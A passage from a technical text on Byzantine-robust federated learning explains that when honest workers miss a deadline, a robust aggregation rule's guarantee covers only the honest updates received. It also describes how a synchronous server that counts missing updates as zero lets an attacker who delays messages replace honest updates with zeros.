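Many designers will set a deadline anyway. Suppose four of 20 workers are Byzantine and five honest workers miss the deadline. The server receives 15 updates, 11 of them honest, so a robust rule still has an honest majority. But its guarantee now concerns the average of those 11 honest workers instead of all 16, and the coalition may have chosen which 11. The server should leave missing updates out of the calculation. Blanchard and colleagues' synchronous server counts them as zero, so a coalition that can delay an honest worker's message could replace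 that worker's update with a zero.
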